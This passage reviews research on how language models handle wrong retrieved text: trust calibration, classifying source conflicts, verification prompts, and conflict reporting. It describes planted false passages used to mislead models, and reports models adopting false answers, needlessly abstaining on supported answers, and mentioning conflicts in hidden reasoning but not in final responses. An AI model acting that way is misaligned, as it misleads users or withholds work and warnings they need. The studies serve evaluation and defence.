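where $S(1)$ is its score on right texts and $S(0)$ its score on wrong ones. Suppose that following the text scores 70 points per hundred questions when the texts are right and −65 when they are wrong, which is typical of the methods that Pham Van and Tran tested. The model they used, Qwen3.5-35B, scored about −1 from memory alone. Following the text is then the better rule if more than about 47% of the texts are right, and the worse one otherwise. A system that knows $\pi$ can switch between the two,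 or do better still by judging each question separately.

The size of the disagreement between a model's predictions with and without the text doesn't indicate which is right. AdaCAD, an earlier method, measures this disagreement as the Jensen-Shannon divergence and strengthens the text's influence as it grows, but the divergence is the same if the two distributions are swapped. When Llama-3.1-8B read wrong texts, the average divergence was 0.375 if its own answer was right and 0.367 if it wasn't, a difference well within chance. Among 267 questions that Llama could answer unaided but for which the text was wrong, it answered wrongly 69.7% of the time with AdaCAD, compared with 19.9% with an ordinary prompt.

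Pham Van and Tran's own system first has the model write down what it knows about the facts in the text. It does this six times, because a fact that appears in all six sets of notes is more likely to be true than one that appears once. A small trained network estimates how reliable each note is. The model then reads the question, the text and the notes, and states separately what the text supports and what it knows itself. Finally, a trained classifier estimates the probability $P$ that each candidate answer is right, and adjusts the candidates that come from the text:

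$$\ln\frac{P'}{1-P'} = \ln\frac{P}{1-P} + \ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi} - \ln\frac{\pi_0}{1-\pi_0}$$

Here $\pi_0 = 0.25$ is the share of right texts in the classifier's training data. Suppose the classifier assigns a probability of 0.40 to thoracentesis, the answer in the text. If 80% of the texts in this collection are right, the adjusted probability is 0.89 and the system answers thoracentesis. If only 10% are right, the adjusted probability is 0.18 and the system gives the model's own answer or abstains.

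To test the system, the researchers built GRACE from questions about facts in Wikidata, a public database. Each question comes with four versions of the context: one with the right facts, one without the key fact, one with a false fact in place of the key fact, and one with both the right fact and the false one. The model's knowledge is the same for all four, so any change in its answer comes from the context. Each score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

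| | Qwen3.5-35B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Pham Van and Tran's system | 45.3 | 35.0 |
| Best other method | 29.4 | 27.5 |
| Ordinary prompt | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Their system, false fact in place of the right one | 17.9 | −4.1 |
| Ordinary prompt, false fact in place of the right one | −63.9 | −19.1 |

The notes were the most important part, and removing them lowered Qwen's score by 21.7 points. With Qwen, the system took 5.2 seconds per question, while other methods that call a model several times took 2.8 to 20.4 seconds. Using one set of notes instead of six reduced the time to 3.7 seconds and the score to 41.6.

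The researchers had also developed the system on GRACE, so their test on ClashEval is more informative. They fixed their predictions in advance and ran the system on 10,942 questions, 89% of them with altered documents. With Llama, it scored −29.1, 11.1 points better than an ordinary prompt, but abstaining from every question would have scored 0. A method that ignored the document and often abstained scored −9.5. The classifier, trained on database facts, judged the new passages badly, giving an average probability of 0.49 to answers that were right 18% of the time.

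The system also can't make up for knowledge the model lacks. On yes-or-no questions about housing law, Qwen was wrong 60% of the time on its own. The full system scored 2.0 on these questions, compared with 11.4 for an ordinary prompt.

The prior is the hardest part to supply in practice. On GRACE, Pham Van and Tran could set it to the true share of correct texts because they had made the texts. A hospital would have to estimate it by checking a sample. If experts found that 80 of 100 retrieved answers were correct, the true share would probably lie between 71% and 87%, which is precise enough to be useful. The hospital would have to repeat the check whenever the documents or the questions changed. Even a good estimate for the whole collection wouldn't show whether the article about this patient was wrong.

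### Why do the sources disagree?

When a system retrieves more texts, they often disagree, and the best response depends on why. Suppose one article recommends pericardiocentesis and another recommends surgery. If they differ because they describe hospitals with different equipment, the answer should include both recommendations. If surgeons really disagree, it should present both views neutrally. If one article predates newer guidelines, the answer should follow the newer article, and if one is wrong, the answer should ignore it.

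*Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether cheap models can identify the reason for a conflict. It used 458 search queries, each with about nine Google results. Cattan and colleagues (2025) had sorted the queries into these four kinds of disagreement plus a class for no conflict. The eleven models tested are decision models, which return a probability for each of a fixed set of options instead of writing text. Two Gemini models were the baseline. The table shows results for the 406 test queries.

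| | Accuracy | Cost per 1,000 queries | Time per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven decision models | 50.0–67.0% | up to $0.41 | 0.26–0.72 s |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.3% | $1.66 | 1.55 s |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 70.0% | $3.65 | 2.18 s |

Always choosing "no conflict" would have scored 35%, so all the models found some real differences, but even the best was wrong on 30% of the queries. Combining two models saved money with little loss of accuracy. Khatri and colleagues took the quarter of queries on which a decision model was least confident and sent them to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Eight of the eleven combinations were statistically tied with Gemini alone, at 25% to 37% of its cost. With only 406 queries, though, the test could have missed a loss of a few points.

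False sources are the most dangerous reason for a disagreement, but the dataset had only five examples of them, so the researchers planted a wrong answer in one result for each of 96 queries on which the sources had agreed. Gemini 3.8 Flash identified 52.1% of these cases as misinformation and wrongly flagged 3.1% of the unaltered originals. One decision model identified 66.7% but wrongly flagged 17.7% of the originals. This test is easier than the stab wound example, which had only one article, because the planted answer contradicted other results. If several websites had copied the same error, comparing them would make it look more reliable.

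Giving the model the reason for a disagreement between sources improved its answers only when that reason was identified accurately enough. Khatri and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash write answers, and two other Gemini runs judged whether each answer handled the disagreement properly. With no reason given, 87.9% of the answers did so according to one judge and 91.1% according to the other. With the correct reason, the figures were 95.3% and 96.8%. With the reason Gemini 2.5 Flash had predicted, the first judge's figure was 3.7 points higher than with no reason, while the second's was 1.5 points lower, which was not statistically significant. Neither judge had the search results, so an answer could pass without representing its sources accurately.

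### Does it help to ask the model to check?

A simpler approach is to tell the model to check the text before using it. *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) compared several such prompts on 3,629 questions about news events. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote a passage supporting the right answer, one supporting a false answer and an inconclusive one. The baseline prompt warned that the text might be wrong and asked the model for the answer it believed. The "Verify" prompt told the model to check whether the text was sufficient, consistent and trustworthy. It also told the model to base its answer mainly on the text, and to abstain if the text fell short.

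The table gives percentages for events that took place before the models' training data ended.

| Model | False answer adopted, baseline | False answer adopted, Verify | Right with true passage, baseline | Right with true passage, Verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.9 | 86.8 | 77.4 | 55.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8 | 86.8 | 82.9 | 65.0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82.1 | 91.6 | 84.2 | 65.8 |
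| GPT-5.1 | 42.7 | 74.8 | 92.3 | 62.5 |
| o4-mini | 33.9 | 87.0 | 85.8 | 64.2 |

Asking the models to check the passage made every model worse with both true and false passages. A well-written false passage is consistent and relevant, so it passes most of the checks. With true passages, the models mostly lost correct answers by abstaining, which accounted for 97.5% of GPT-5.1's losses. Joren and colleagues had found that 2024 models answered even when the text was insufficient, but here a newer model withheld answers that the text supported.

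The Verify prompt combined a check with an instruction to prefer the text, so Lai and Huang tried to separate the two on 902 questions about events after the training cutoff. The instruction without any check made all five models adopt more false answers. For o4-mini, the rate rose from 82.3% to 97.3%, compared with 95.6% under Verify. The instruction to prefer the text therefore seems to account for most of the increase for o4-mini, although the prompts also differed in other wording.

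Another prompt asked the models to weigh the text against their own knowledge and prefer their knowledge when the text seemed wrong. This lowered o4-mini's rate to 69.0% but changed the other four models' rates by less than 2 points. These results don't clearly show a failure to weigh evidence, because the models could rarely answer questions about such recent events on their own, and a coherent news report is the best evidence a model has about an event it knows nothing about.

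The most successful prompt warned that the text could be deliberately misleading and told the model to trust its own knowledge in a conflict. For the older events, all five models adopted fewer false answers than with the baseline prompt, and their accuracy with true passages changed by less than a point. Lai and Huang also report that the warning restored 82.5% to 98.9% of the correct answers that Verify had displaced. This overstates the benefit, because they counted only answers that were right under the baseline prompt, and returning to that prompt would have restored them all. The drop in false answers relative to the baseline is better evidence for the warning. For o4-mini on the 902 recent events, the rate of adopting false answers fell from 82.3% to 75.2%, while accuracy on true passages fell by 2.5 points.

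Relying on the model's own knowledge should do the most harm when the model firmly holds a wrong answer and the text is right. This harm could be hard to see in the average for true passages, which includes many questions that the model already answers correctly or knows nothing about. Separate results for firmly held wrong answers would show whether the warning keeps the model from correcting them.

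### Does the model tell the user?

When a system can't tell whether the model or the text is right, it can still report that they disagree. Luo and colleagues tested how often GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro do this. They started with 150 exam questions in health, psychology and economics, and kept 86 that had a plausible wrong answer and that every model answered correctly at least 80% of the time. Another model then wrote documents supporting the wrong answers. One document recommends thoracentesis for the stabbed patient and dismisses his normal breath sounds as a misleading early sign.

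In a multiple-choice test with these and two other sets of documents, the models gave a short justification with each answer. Only about a third of the responses mentioned the conflict. GPT-5.4 mentioned it most often. Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek mentioned it more often in their reasoning than in the justification, so a user who saw only the final response would often miss the warning. Claude mentioned it more often in the justification. Responses that mentioned the conflict were more likely to keep the right answer, but some followed the document anyway, especially those from Gemini and Qwen.

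Luo and colleagues also asked the models for help with realistic tasks. For the stab wound, one request was to use the false document to expand personal study notes, and the other was to use it to update an emergency department's trauma protocol. A careful assistant should be more cautious about the protocol. Only Claude and GPT-5.4 were less willing to carry out high-stakes requests like this, and the models weren't much more likely to mention the conflict. Claude tended to refuse, while GPT-5.4 tended to do the task and correct the error. Correcting the error is probably more useful to the doctor, as long as the correction is easy to see.

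The models reported nearly all the conflicts in the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of those in the most plausible ones, where readers would also be least likely to notice them. Part of this pattern follows from the method, because the same models rated the plausibility, and a model is unlikely to report a conflict in a document it rates as plausible. Ratings from doctors, psychologists and economists would show how many of the unreported errors an expert would have caught.

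The experiment used no system prompt (standing instructions that a developer can add to every conversation). An instruction to report any contradiction between a document and the model's own knowledge might make the models report conflicts considerably more often. It could also produce more false alarms, because the models sometimes reported a conflict even when the document was accurate.
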